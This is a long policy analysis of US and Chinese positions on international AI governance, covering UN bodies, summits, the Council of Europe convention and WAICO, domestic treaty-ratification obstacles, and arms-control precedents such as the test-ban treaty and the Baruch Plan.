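| General Assembly | All UN members | Consensus or majority vote | Recommend |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Each government chooses whether to endorse | State political commitments |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | The experts agree on a report | Inform governments |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society | It takes no binding decisions | Exchange views |
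| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Each party applies the rules at home | Bind its parties |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | States that join it | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Coordinate policy and run joint projects |

### American leadership under Biden

The Biden administration wanted the United States to write the first global texts on AI. Its General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which covered only civilian uses, encouraged countries to make AI safe and to help poorer countries benefit from it. It also called on them not to use systems that could not comply with human rights law. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the resolution.

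Washington also worked in smaller groups that it found easier to steer. In May 2024 the second AI summit, in Seoul, produced a ministerial statement on the risks of frontier models. The United States signed it, but China, which had signed the Bletchley Park declaration six months earlier, did not. In November the Biden administration hosted the first meeting of a network of government AI safety institutes, whose members included nine countries and the European Union but not China.

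American diplomats had the most influence on binding rules during the drafting of the Council of Europe convention. They wanted the treaty to cover private companies only where a country chose to apply it to them, while the European Commission wanted to cover companies by default. The two sides settled on a clause that lets each party choose how to cover companies. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* described the result as a mixture of EU and US priorities, with a risk-based approach that resembles the EU's AI Act. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, also pointed to the trade-offs negotiators made to reach consensus.

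The convention's duties are binding but leave a lot to each government. A party must assess and document risks to human rights and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it makes that decision itself. It must also report its progress to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The convention has no international inspectorate, and its exemption for national security lets a government keep its intelligence agencies' AI outside the treaty.

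The United States signed the treaty on the first day, alongside the EU, Britain, Israel, Norway and several smaller European countries, according to the Council of the EU. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without ratifying it, which might have required the Senate's consent. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, wrote in August that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the treaty and no state had ratified it, so the EU's ratification is the only one.

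The convention needs four more ratifications, and would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if the last of the four came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027. European governments have been slow to ratify it, although their own organisation sponsored it. American inaction is not the main obstacle, because the United States could supply only one of the four ratifications.

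### The refusals of 2025

In February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration, the United States declined to endorse the closing statement of the Paris summit, which called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable. About 60 countries endorsed it, including China.

Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best available guide to the American objection. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also wanted American AI to remain "the gold standard worldwide". Without naming China, he warned other countries that buying technology from authoritarian governments would give those governments power over them.

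Britain also declined to sign, but for almost the opposite reason, that the text was too weak. It said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

The AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025 said the United States supported cooperation among like-minded countries, but complained that too many international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct with a cultural agenda at odds with American values. The complaint about regulation applies mostly to Europe and the UN. The plan also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance through international bodies.

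Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." He also rejected global governance of AI and described concerns about social equity, climate and existential risk as ideological obstacles to progress.

No UN body had the power to control AI centrally, and none was about to get it. Kratsios may have been objecting to where the UN's work could lead, as American diplomats did over the Geneva meeting on military AI. That worry is reasonable because negotiators often turn voluntary texts into treaties, but the same reasoning lets a government object to almost any discussion, however modest.

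### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI by consensus in August 2025. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish an annual report that summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI without prescribing policy. No more than two members can have the same nationality, which limits the United States and China to a twentieth of the seats each, although their companies build most of the leading models.

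The Assembly usually makes appointments of this kind without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 UN members did not vote. Newsday reported that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

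Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

A scientific panel that can only summarise research cannot regulate or stifle anything itself, but its reports could influence the people who write rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has no power over emissions, yet governments have relied on its reports in climate negotiations for decades. The US objection makes more sense if American officials expected something similar with AI. However, voting no did not stop the panel and may have reduced American influence over how it works.

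Other countries had narrower complaints. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The United States could have made similar demands without rejecting the panel's mandate.

China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. This would suit many developing countries. It would also shift the panel's attention towards access and away from the dangers of the most advanced models, some of which are Chinese, although the panel could study both.

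The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting with no power to make rules. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Under its terms, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments didn't have to negotiate or sign a common text. Magliveras concluded that neither body could produce binding law and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty on AI. So for now, the dispute over these two bodies is about who will supply the facts and set the agenda for any later rules.

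### What both governments accepted in New Delhi

The New Delhi summit took place in the same month as the vote on the panel, and this time both governments endorsed the closing declaration. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and for more people to share in the technology's benefits. Its practical measures were voluntary and included a charter on widening access to AI and a shared collection of tools for testing and improving AI systems.

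Neither government agreed to limit a model, open a data centre to inspectors or submit to a new regulator. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated in his speech there that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The Indian hosts had written a text he could endorse without giving up that position.

The contrast with the panel suggests that Washington objects more to permanent institutions than to statements. Governments can forget a declaration after a summit, but a panel reports every year and a secretariat seeks further tasks. Washington's refusal to sign in Paris doesn't fit this explanation, because the Paris statement was no more binding than the one in New Delhi. Washington probably objected to the Paris statement's emphasis on sustainability and inclusion, since Kratsios later criticised similar concerns at the Security Council.

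The United States was meanwhile writing its own multilateral texts. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on secure supply chains for AI and chips, with a group of friendly countries. India joined during the New Delhi summit. The Trump administration is therefore willing to make international AI agreements, at least when it chooses the members and the subject.

### How China moved towards its own organisation

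Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It called for respect for national sovereignty and opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. It also supported UN discussions about creating an international institution to govern AI.

The General Assembly resolution that China led in July 2024 covered the part of this programme that was easiest to support. It called on richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure and access to AI. It also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment. The United States joined the consensus, but China could use that phrase to argue against American restrictions on chip exports.

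In Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The White House had published its Action Plan three days earlier. China had almost certainly begun preparing the proposal before then, but the timing made the contrast between the two countries obvious.

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi Jinping called it an answer to "the call of the Global South". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some of the UN's prestige, though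 it is not part of the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

### WAICO's members and legal powers

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members a few weeks after the signing. Sixteen are in its Asian group (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Vietnam, Kenya and South Africa. By 9 November the total had reached 38, according to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman.

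SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure looks high, because the members have about 40% of the world's people, and China alone has more than two-fifths of those. The members do not include India, the United States, Japan or any European Union country.

Some WAICO members also belong to the Western side of this dispute. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention the day it opened for signature and later joined WAICO. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also founding members, and the United States named all three in its November rule on shipments of advanced chips. They have good reason to maintain relations with both suppliers, the United States and China.

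The founding agreement covers only civilian AI. According to Magliveras, the organisation's functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, and encouraging open-source development. The organisation is also meant to "align and coordinate" members' strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these functions includes the power to license models, cap compute or inspect data centres.

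A Council of all members will make decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. At least two-thirds of the members must be present. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes would carry a decision. China has no formal veto, so it could be outvoted.

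That protection would be weaker at the start, because the agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. With three members, two would make a quorum. Magliveras warned that WAICO could then work like a bilateral arrangement, with a couple of countries taking decisions for an organisation that claims to speak for the world.

The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to its published decision, and Guo said China was the first country to ratify. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet. If a third country follows and the rest are slow, China and Russia could realistically adopt the organisation's first rules of procedure between them. They would probably wait for more members, though, since the point of WAICO is to look inclusive.

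Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, provided it does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund a body that coordinates standards for its products, if the Council approved. Members can leave with a year's notice.

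WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe convention are both treaties on AI, but only the convention sets rules for AI systems themselves. Once WAICO's agreement is in force, it will legally bind China, mainly to pay its share and help run an organisation that China proposed and hosts. Ratifying it places no new limits on Chinese AI development.

WAICO could become more influential later. Magliveras suggested that it might adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would find those principles hard to ignore if it ever drafted its own rules. The first suggestion is doubtful, because a function such as coordinating standards does not normally include the power to impose them. The second is more plausible, because thirty-eight countries that had already agreed on a text would have a head start in any UN negotiation.

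### Why China supports the UN

China's support for the UN could reflect a sincere preference for rules that every country helps to write. Its position has been fairly steady since 2023. Many developing countries share it, and they have reason to, since most were not invited to the early summits or to the network of safety institutes. China has also spent money and diplomatic effort on capacity-building, which a government interested only in appearances might not have done.

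On a less generous reading, China gains influence through the UN while giving up little. It has the support of many friendly governments in the General Assembly, whose resolutions cannot restrict Chinese companies. Emphasising sovereignty protects its censorship and surveillance from foreign criticism. Training officials and supplying models abroad also creates customers for Chinese technology. SESEC compared WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure, and left open whether WAICO would lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

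These readings are compatible, since a country that usually wins votes in a forum can sincerely believe that the forum is fair. But where they conflict, influence explains China's behaviour better. China declined the Seoul summit statement on frontier risks, which might have led to limits on its own models, and it built WAICO outside the UN while calling the UN the proper place for AI governance. Defenders would reply that the UN is slow and that WAICO is open to everyone.

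China could make the generous reading more convincing by supporting a UN process that examined Chinese frontier models as closely as American ones. WAICO's early decisions could also show some independence from its host, for example if members adopt a standard that Chinese companies oppose and China accepts it.

### Why the United States refuses

The administration says global governance would hold back innovation and threaten freedom. This argument has some merit. WAICO's members include Belarus, Iran, Myanmar and Nicaragua, whose governments are unlikely to write standards that protect free speech. Governments could easily use a rule against "harmful" information to suppress criticism. The administration's objections are also not just an excuse, since it dislikes regulation at home too.

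The explanation is less convincing for the UN panel, which can't regulate, and for European rules, since the EU is not an authoritarian bloc. It is also hard to reconcile with chip export controls, through which the American government itself decides who may use the most important hardware. A desire to protect the American lead would explain both the support for those controls and the opposition to foreign regulation. Lovelace's reference to economic and strategic competition and Vance's "gold standard" also suggest this motive.

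Some of the American opposition is ideological, beyond the aim of protecting dominance. A purely calculating government would probably have signed the Paris statement, as China did, because signing had no downside and refusing annoyed its allies. American officials have been open about what they dislike in these texts.

The Biden administration also wanted to keep the American lead in AI, but it thought that writing the first UN resolution on AI and helping to draft a treaty would protect American interests. The Trump administration expects international rules to constrain the United States even if American diplomats help write them. Staying out of the negotiations makes such constraints more likely, because the other governments will have less reason to take American concerns into account.

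## Domestic obstacles to treaties in Washington and Beijing

An American president who wanted a binding AI treaty would have to get it through the Senate, where it could easily fail. China's legislature is unlikely to reject anything the Communist Party's leaders want, so the limits on what China will accept come earlier, in the instructions its negotiators receive.

### The two-thirds vote and the ways around it

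A treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which can recommend it, advise against it or do nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so it can remain in committee for decades. If it reaches the full Senate, a simple majority can amend the text or attach conditions. Final approval requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting, or 67 if all 100 vote.

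A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which means 34 senators can block one. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president who negotiated AI limits with China would need many votes from the other party.

Presidents mostly avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by using executive agreements, which still bind the country under international law. These make up more than 90% of US international agreements, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Some rest on an act of Congress or an earlier treaty, and others on the president's own constitutional powers. Political commitments, such as Biden's declaration on military AI, don't need approval from Congress.

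| Form | Approval needed at home | Binding under international law | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | Yes | In practice, the president alone |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | Yes | Presidents claim the power; some scholars disagree |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | None | Yes | The president alone |
| Political commitment | None | No | The president alone |

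A 1961 law generally bars the government from agreeing to militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons except through a treaty or further legislation. A serious cap on autonomous weapons would surely count. Congress could approve one by ordinary legislation, as it did for an interim nuclear agreement with the Soviet Union in 1972, but 41 senators can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate. When approving several arms control treaties, the Senate has also declared that it will consider such limits only as treaties.

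A cap on training runs by private companies might fall outside the 1961 law, but a president's promise to Beijing would not by itself bind American companies. The president would need an existing statute that gave the government power to enforce the cap, or a new one from Congress, which has so far been unable to agree on that kind of AI regulation.

Leaving an agreement is much easier than joining one. Presidents have routinely withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and courts have declined to stop them. In 2020 the Justice Department argued that withdrawal is the president's exclusive power and that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice. That year Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect, and Trump ordered it again on his first day back in office.

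### The test-ban treaty

Both countries have signed a treaty and then failed to ratify it, as with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. China signed in September 1996, right after the United States, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them, including China and the United States, had not done so by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

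President Bill Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Four months later Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told Clinton that the treaty was "very low" on the committee's list of priorities (Congressional Research Service, 2001). It remained in committee until Republican leaders scheduled a vote at short notice in October 1999. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but the vote went ahead.

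The treaty got 48 votes in favour and 51 against, with one senator answering "present", according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). That was 19 short of the 67 it needed. Only four Republicans supported it, according to *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, a report by an American government information service. Even if all 45 Democrats had voted for it, the treaty would have needed at least 22 Republicans.

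Opponents argued mainly that small secret tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. The first worry had some basis, since in 2001 American intelligence agencies were bitterly divided over whether Russia had been secretly conducting very small tests, according to a New York Times report that the Congressional Research Service cited. But VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, pointed out that the treaty's on-site inspections can start only after all 44 countries ratify. By rejecting the treaty, senators therefore also delayed inspections that would have made it easier to verify.

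Many of those who voted no still wanted the United States to continue its voluntary moratorium on testing. They objected more to a permanent legal duty than to the restraint itself. Similarly, a president might get wide support for a temporary AI pause but very little for a treaty that made it permanent.

Before the Senate voted on the test ban treaty, Biden, then a senator, said the vote was about "ending the regime of arms control". This was too gloomy, since the Senate approved two more nuclear treaties with Russia by 2010, but it has never voted on the test ban again. In 2001 the new Bush administration skipped a conference on bringing the treaty into force, and a State Department official explained that "we're not going to ratify", according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

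The Acronym Institute reported that President Jiang Zemin promised in March 1999, before the Senate vote, to submit the treaty for ratification. Two weeks after the vote, The Independent reported, Sha Zukang, a senior Chinese arms control official, accused the United States of signalling that it would sign treaties but not ratify them. He said that China would not test before its legislature had ratified the treaty, and that the American vote would not change China's position.

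China's legislature has still not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *China plays bigger role in nuclear nonproliferation*, an opinion piece from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, argued that China had sufficient reason to wait for the United States, noting that the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and China only 45. A permanent ban would preserve the American advantage in test data, much as a freeze on compute would preserve an American lead in chips.

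China had also disliked the treaty's rules on inspections. It objected to basing them on evidence from spy satellites and other national means of surveillance, because few countries had them, according to the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian think tank. It also wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member executive council, or 34 members, but the final text requires only 30. China signed anyway, so these objections probably aren't enough to explain the long delay.

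The ban has worked fairly well even without entering into force. Countries have conducted fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. But they can easily abandon this restraint. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which both deny. Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023, blaming the American failure to ratify.

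An unratified AI treaty would probably restrain its signatories less than an unratified nuclear test ban, because seismometers around the world can detect most nuclear explosions but not training runs. A government that broke its AI commitments would therefore be less likely to face immediate criticism.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump signed a memorandum ordering the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that these organisations no longer served American interests. The full list is in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

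The break was smaller than it sounds from the number of organizations on the list, which include the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. For UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, found the symbolism obvious but the practical effect harder to measure, partly because the administration was already disengaging from some of these bodies.

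A few entries should still worry anyone hoping for an AI treaty. The UN climate convention is included even though the Senate approved it in 1992, so a partner can't assume that Senate approval will make an American commitment last. The UN Register of Conventional Arms is also included, though it is among the mildest forms of arms control and relies on governments to report their arms imports and exports voluntarily. A government that objects to such a register seems unlikely to join a similar one for AI data centres.

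China stopped reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms for about a decade from the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China.

In the repeated game described earlier, each side has less reason for restraint if it doubts that the other will stay in the agreement. Suppose China puts a weight of 0.8 on the next round but sees a 10% chance each round that a new American policy will end the deal. The effective weight is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. That is above the 0.5 needed when each side cares only about its own payoff, but below the 0.78 needed when each also values its lead. China might then cheat on, or refuse, a deal it would have kept with a more reliable partner.

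A deal can reduce the damage from a broken promise if each side gives up something small at a time and can quickly resume what it stopped. China would find it much harder to accept an agreement that required it to dismantle data centres first and receive American concessions years later.

### Companies, Congress and the White House

In late 2026, some of the leading AI companies were asking for more American AI regulation, although people often blame industry lobbying for the lack of it. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

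*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the proposals under five principles. Developers would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing and audits. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A "speed limit" would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The last principle covers pacing frontier development more generally.

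VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. But in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible if that reception came mostly from Washington.

In September, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in two television interviews, warning about China and saying that AI companies were responsible for making their products safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The AI-related bill due for a House vote that week dealt with electricity costs. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year", and *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described the industry's warnings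 as meeting political intransigence. By late October, lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI executives, whom they had come to see as a political liability (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*).

The best-known opponent of the companies' proposals is David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", who still advises the president. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather let people sue over harmful products than have the government approve models in advance. He also told Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since Anthropic was at the frontier and didn't need anyone's permission.

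That last argument leaves out why companies want a common rule. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't, just as a country may lose its lead. Sacks is right that the leading companies have more room to slow down than anyone else, but each would still risk slowing down while the others did not.

VandeHei and Allen reported that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. In October, Sacks had objected more specifically to a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

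The complaint about the threshold is reasonable, because as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of any given size, so a fixed threshold covers more of them every year. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold over time or exempting companies with low revenue. The broader charge is harder to judge, because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so they may benefit from rules they sincerely think are necessary.

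The White House accepts some safety measures if they are voluntary. On 3 December it said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. These steps follow from commitments the companies signed with Trump in September. An administration that relies on promises from American companies is unlikely to want a treaty with China that would require it to regulate them by law.

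### What American voters want

American voters don't seem to be the obstacle. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data.

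These polls included no question about a treaty. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, or may want China to slow down first. Voters might also turn against a treaty once politicians started arguing about its drawbacks. The polls are better evidence that Congress could regulate AI companies at home without angering most voters.

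Even strong public support might not be enough to get a treaty ratified. Polls before the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 found that large majorities of Americans favoured it. Few people choose a senator because of a treaty, and the Senate gives small states as many votes as large ones. The 17 least populous states have only about 7% of the population but elect 34 senators, enough to block a treaty, though those states don't vote as a bloc.

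### Who decides in Beijing

In China, the State Council, or cabinet, oversees treaty negotiations. It submits important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, and the president carries out the committee's decision. A 2023 law on foreign relations places the process under the leadership of the Communist Party, which Xi Jinping heads. The Standing Committee very rarely, if ever, rejects a treaty that the party's leaders want.

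The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement founding WAICO, China's new AI organisation, less than four months after China signed it, but has not approved the test-ban treaty in thirty years. The legislature's procedures can't explain that difference, so China's leaders must have wanted the WAICO agreement much more than the test-ban treaty.

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also leads, and not to the State Council or the foreign ministry. A Chinese diplomat in Geneva therefore probably can't promise much about autonomous weapons unless the military has already agreed. American diplomats also have to consult the Pentagon, but Congress, journalists and think tanks can find out more about the Pentagon's work and debate it in public.

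China keeps many basic military facts secret, including how many nuclear warheads it has. Chinese officials have long argued that openness favours the stronger side, because the weaker side relies on its rival not knowing exactly where it is weak. The same reasoning would apply to disclosing an inventory of military AI systems, especially if they depended on a limited supply of advanced chips. It would become less persuasive if China caught up with the United States.

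Another constraint is non-interference, the doctrine that countries should stay out of one another's internal affairs, which China has promoted since the 1950s. Outsiders who tested a Chinese chatbot under a human rights treaty would ask it about Tiananmen Square or Xinjiang, and Beijing would regard their report as interference. Testing whether the chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon would be much less sensitive. Negotiators might therefore get further with China if they dealt with human rights and weapons risks separately.

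China's leaders can set aside their doctrine of sovereignty when they see enough benefit. They accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention and binding rulings on trade disputes when China joined the World Trade Organization. American governments also invoke sovereignty. The White House cited it as one reason for leaving 66 international organisations.

China's development goals also limit what its negotiators can offer. A State Council plan from August 2025 called for more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese officials have to meet targets like these, so they would resist a treaty that made chips scarcer or delayed new products.

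### Binding rules at home

Both countries accept some AI regulation. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Providers must also keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025, Chinese companies have had to label AI-generated content. Beijing enforces these rules but asks for broad, flexible principles in international agreements.

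In the United States, the states were the first to regulate frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, and will fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, Morrison Foerster reported.

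These laws weaken the argument that AI changes too fast for binding rules, but they require much less than a serious treaty would. The American laws mostly require companies to disclose information and follow their own safety plans. China's 2023 rules exempt research and services not offered to the public, so a developer can train a powerful model without being subject to them. None of these laws caps compute or limits either country's armed forces.

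A government also keeps control of its domestic laws. It chooses the inspectors, and it can repeal a law or quietly stop enforcing it if a rival pulls ahead. That makes domestic regulation easier to accept than a treaty, but less useful to the other country. Beijing can't rely on a California law to restrain the Pentagon, and Washington has little way of knowing how strictly China enforces its own rules on a favoured company.

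Domestic laws could still make a treaty easier to reach. If both countries already required independent audits of their largest developers, they could start by agreeing on what the auditors should check. American companies would have less reason to oppose a treaty that mostly required what they were already doing. However, the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so the federal government would have to turn any shared requirements into an international commitment.

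### Does domestic politics explain the result?

One objection to domestic explanations is that two very different political systems have produced much the same result. The United States has an independent Senate, competitive elections and a president who can change course every four years. China has none of these, yet it hasn't accepted a binding limit on AI either. A shared cause, such as the fear of falling behind, would explain both cases more simply.

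Different domestic obstacles can keep both the United States and China from joining a treaty, and removing one obstacle may not remove the other. Lowering the Senate's vote threshold for treaties, for example, would make it easier for the United States to ratify one but would not reduce Chinese military secrecy.

The test-ban treaty suggests that the two countries' obstacles can also be connected. If China really is waiting for the United States to ratify, then the Senate has held up ratification in both countries, and China's inaction is mostly a response to the American failure to ratify rather than a separate domestic failure. This is hard to confirm, because waiting for Washington is also a convenient excuse for a government with its own reasons not to ratify.

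American votes changed after Trump returned to office, which supports the view that domestic politics explains US reluctance. China's position has changed less, which is consistent with its more stable leadership but also with a constant fear of falling behind.

The Senate explains less of the US reluctance than people often assume. It may have been one reason the Biden administration preferred political declarations, but it doesn't explain why the Trump administration rejected texts that needed no ratification. The Senate has never voted on an AI treaty. Its two-thirds requirement for approving treaties will matter much more if a president first agrees to a limit that China would also accept.

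## When rival powers accepted arms control and when they refused

The United States and China both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, accepting a ban on a whole class of weapons and inspections of military and commercial plants. At other times, one or both have refused limits on nuclear weapons. Since 1946, rival powers' decisions on arms control have mostly depended on who was ahead, what each side could verify, what each would have to give up, and which countries the limit left out.

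### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, though fewer than a dozen. The Soviet Union was secretly working on its own and was in no hurry to discuss controls. When the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

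On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to a new UN commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security and bring the world's uranium under its control. The authority would license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors. It alone could study atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise a secret bomb programme.

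This would have made cheating easier to spot. Inspectors would not have had to work out whether a country's plant was making fuel or bombs, because no country would have been allowed to run such a plant. An AI equivalent would let only an international laboratory train frontier models, so any other large training run would be a violation.

The two sides disagreed about who should give something up first. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm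 with no way of checking whether anyone else was building a bomb.

They also disagreed about punishment. Baruch's plan drew heavily on an earlier American report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. But Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no veto to protect violators. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block penalties, including penalties against itself. The new authority would decide by majority vote, and according to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the majority "clearly belonged to the United States".

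On 24 July 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko rejected the Baruch Plan, the US proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan on 31 December, and by early 1947 it had no prospect of being adopted, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb.

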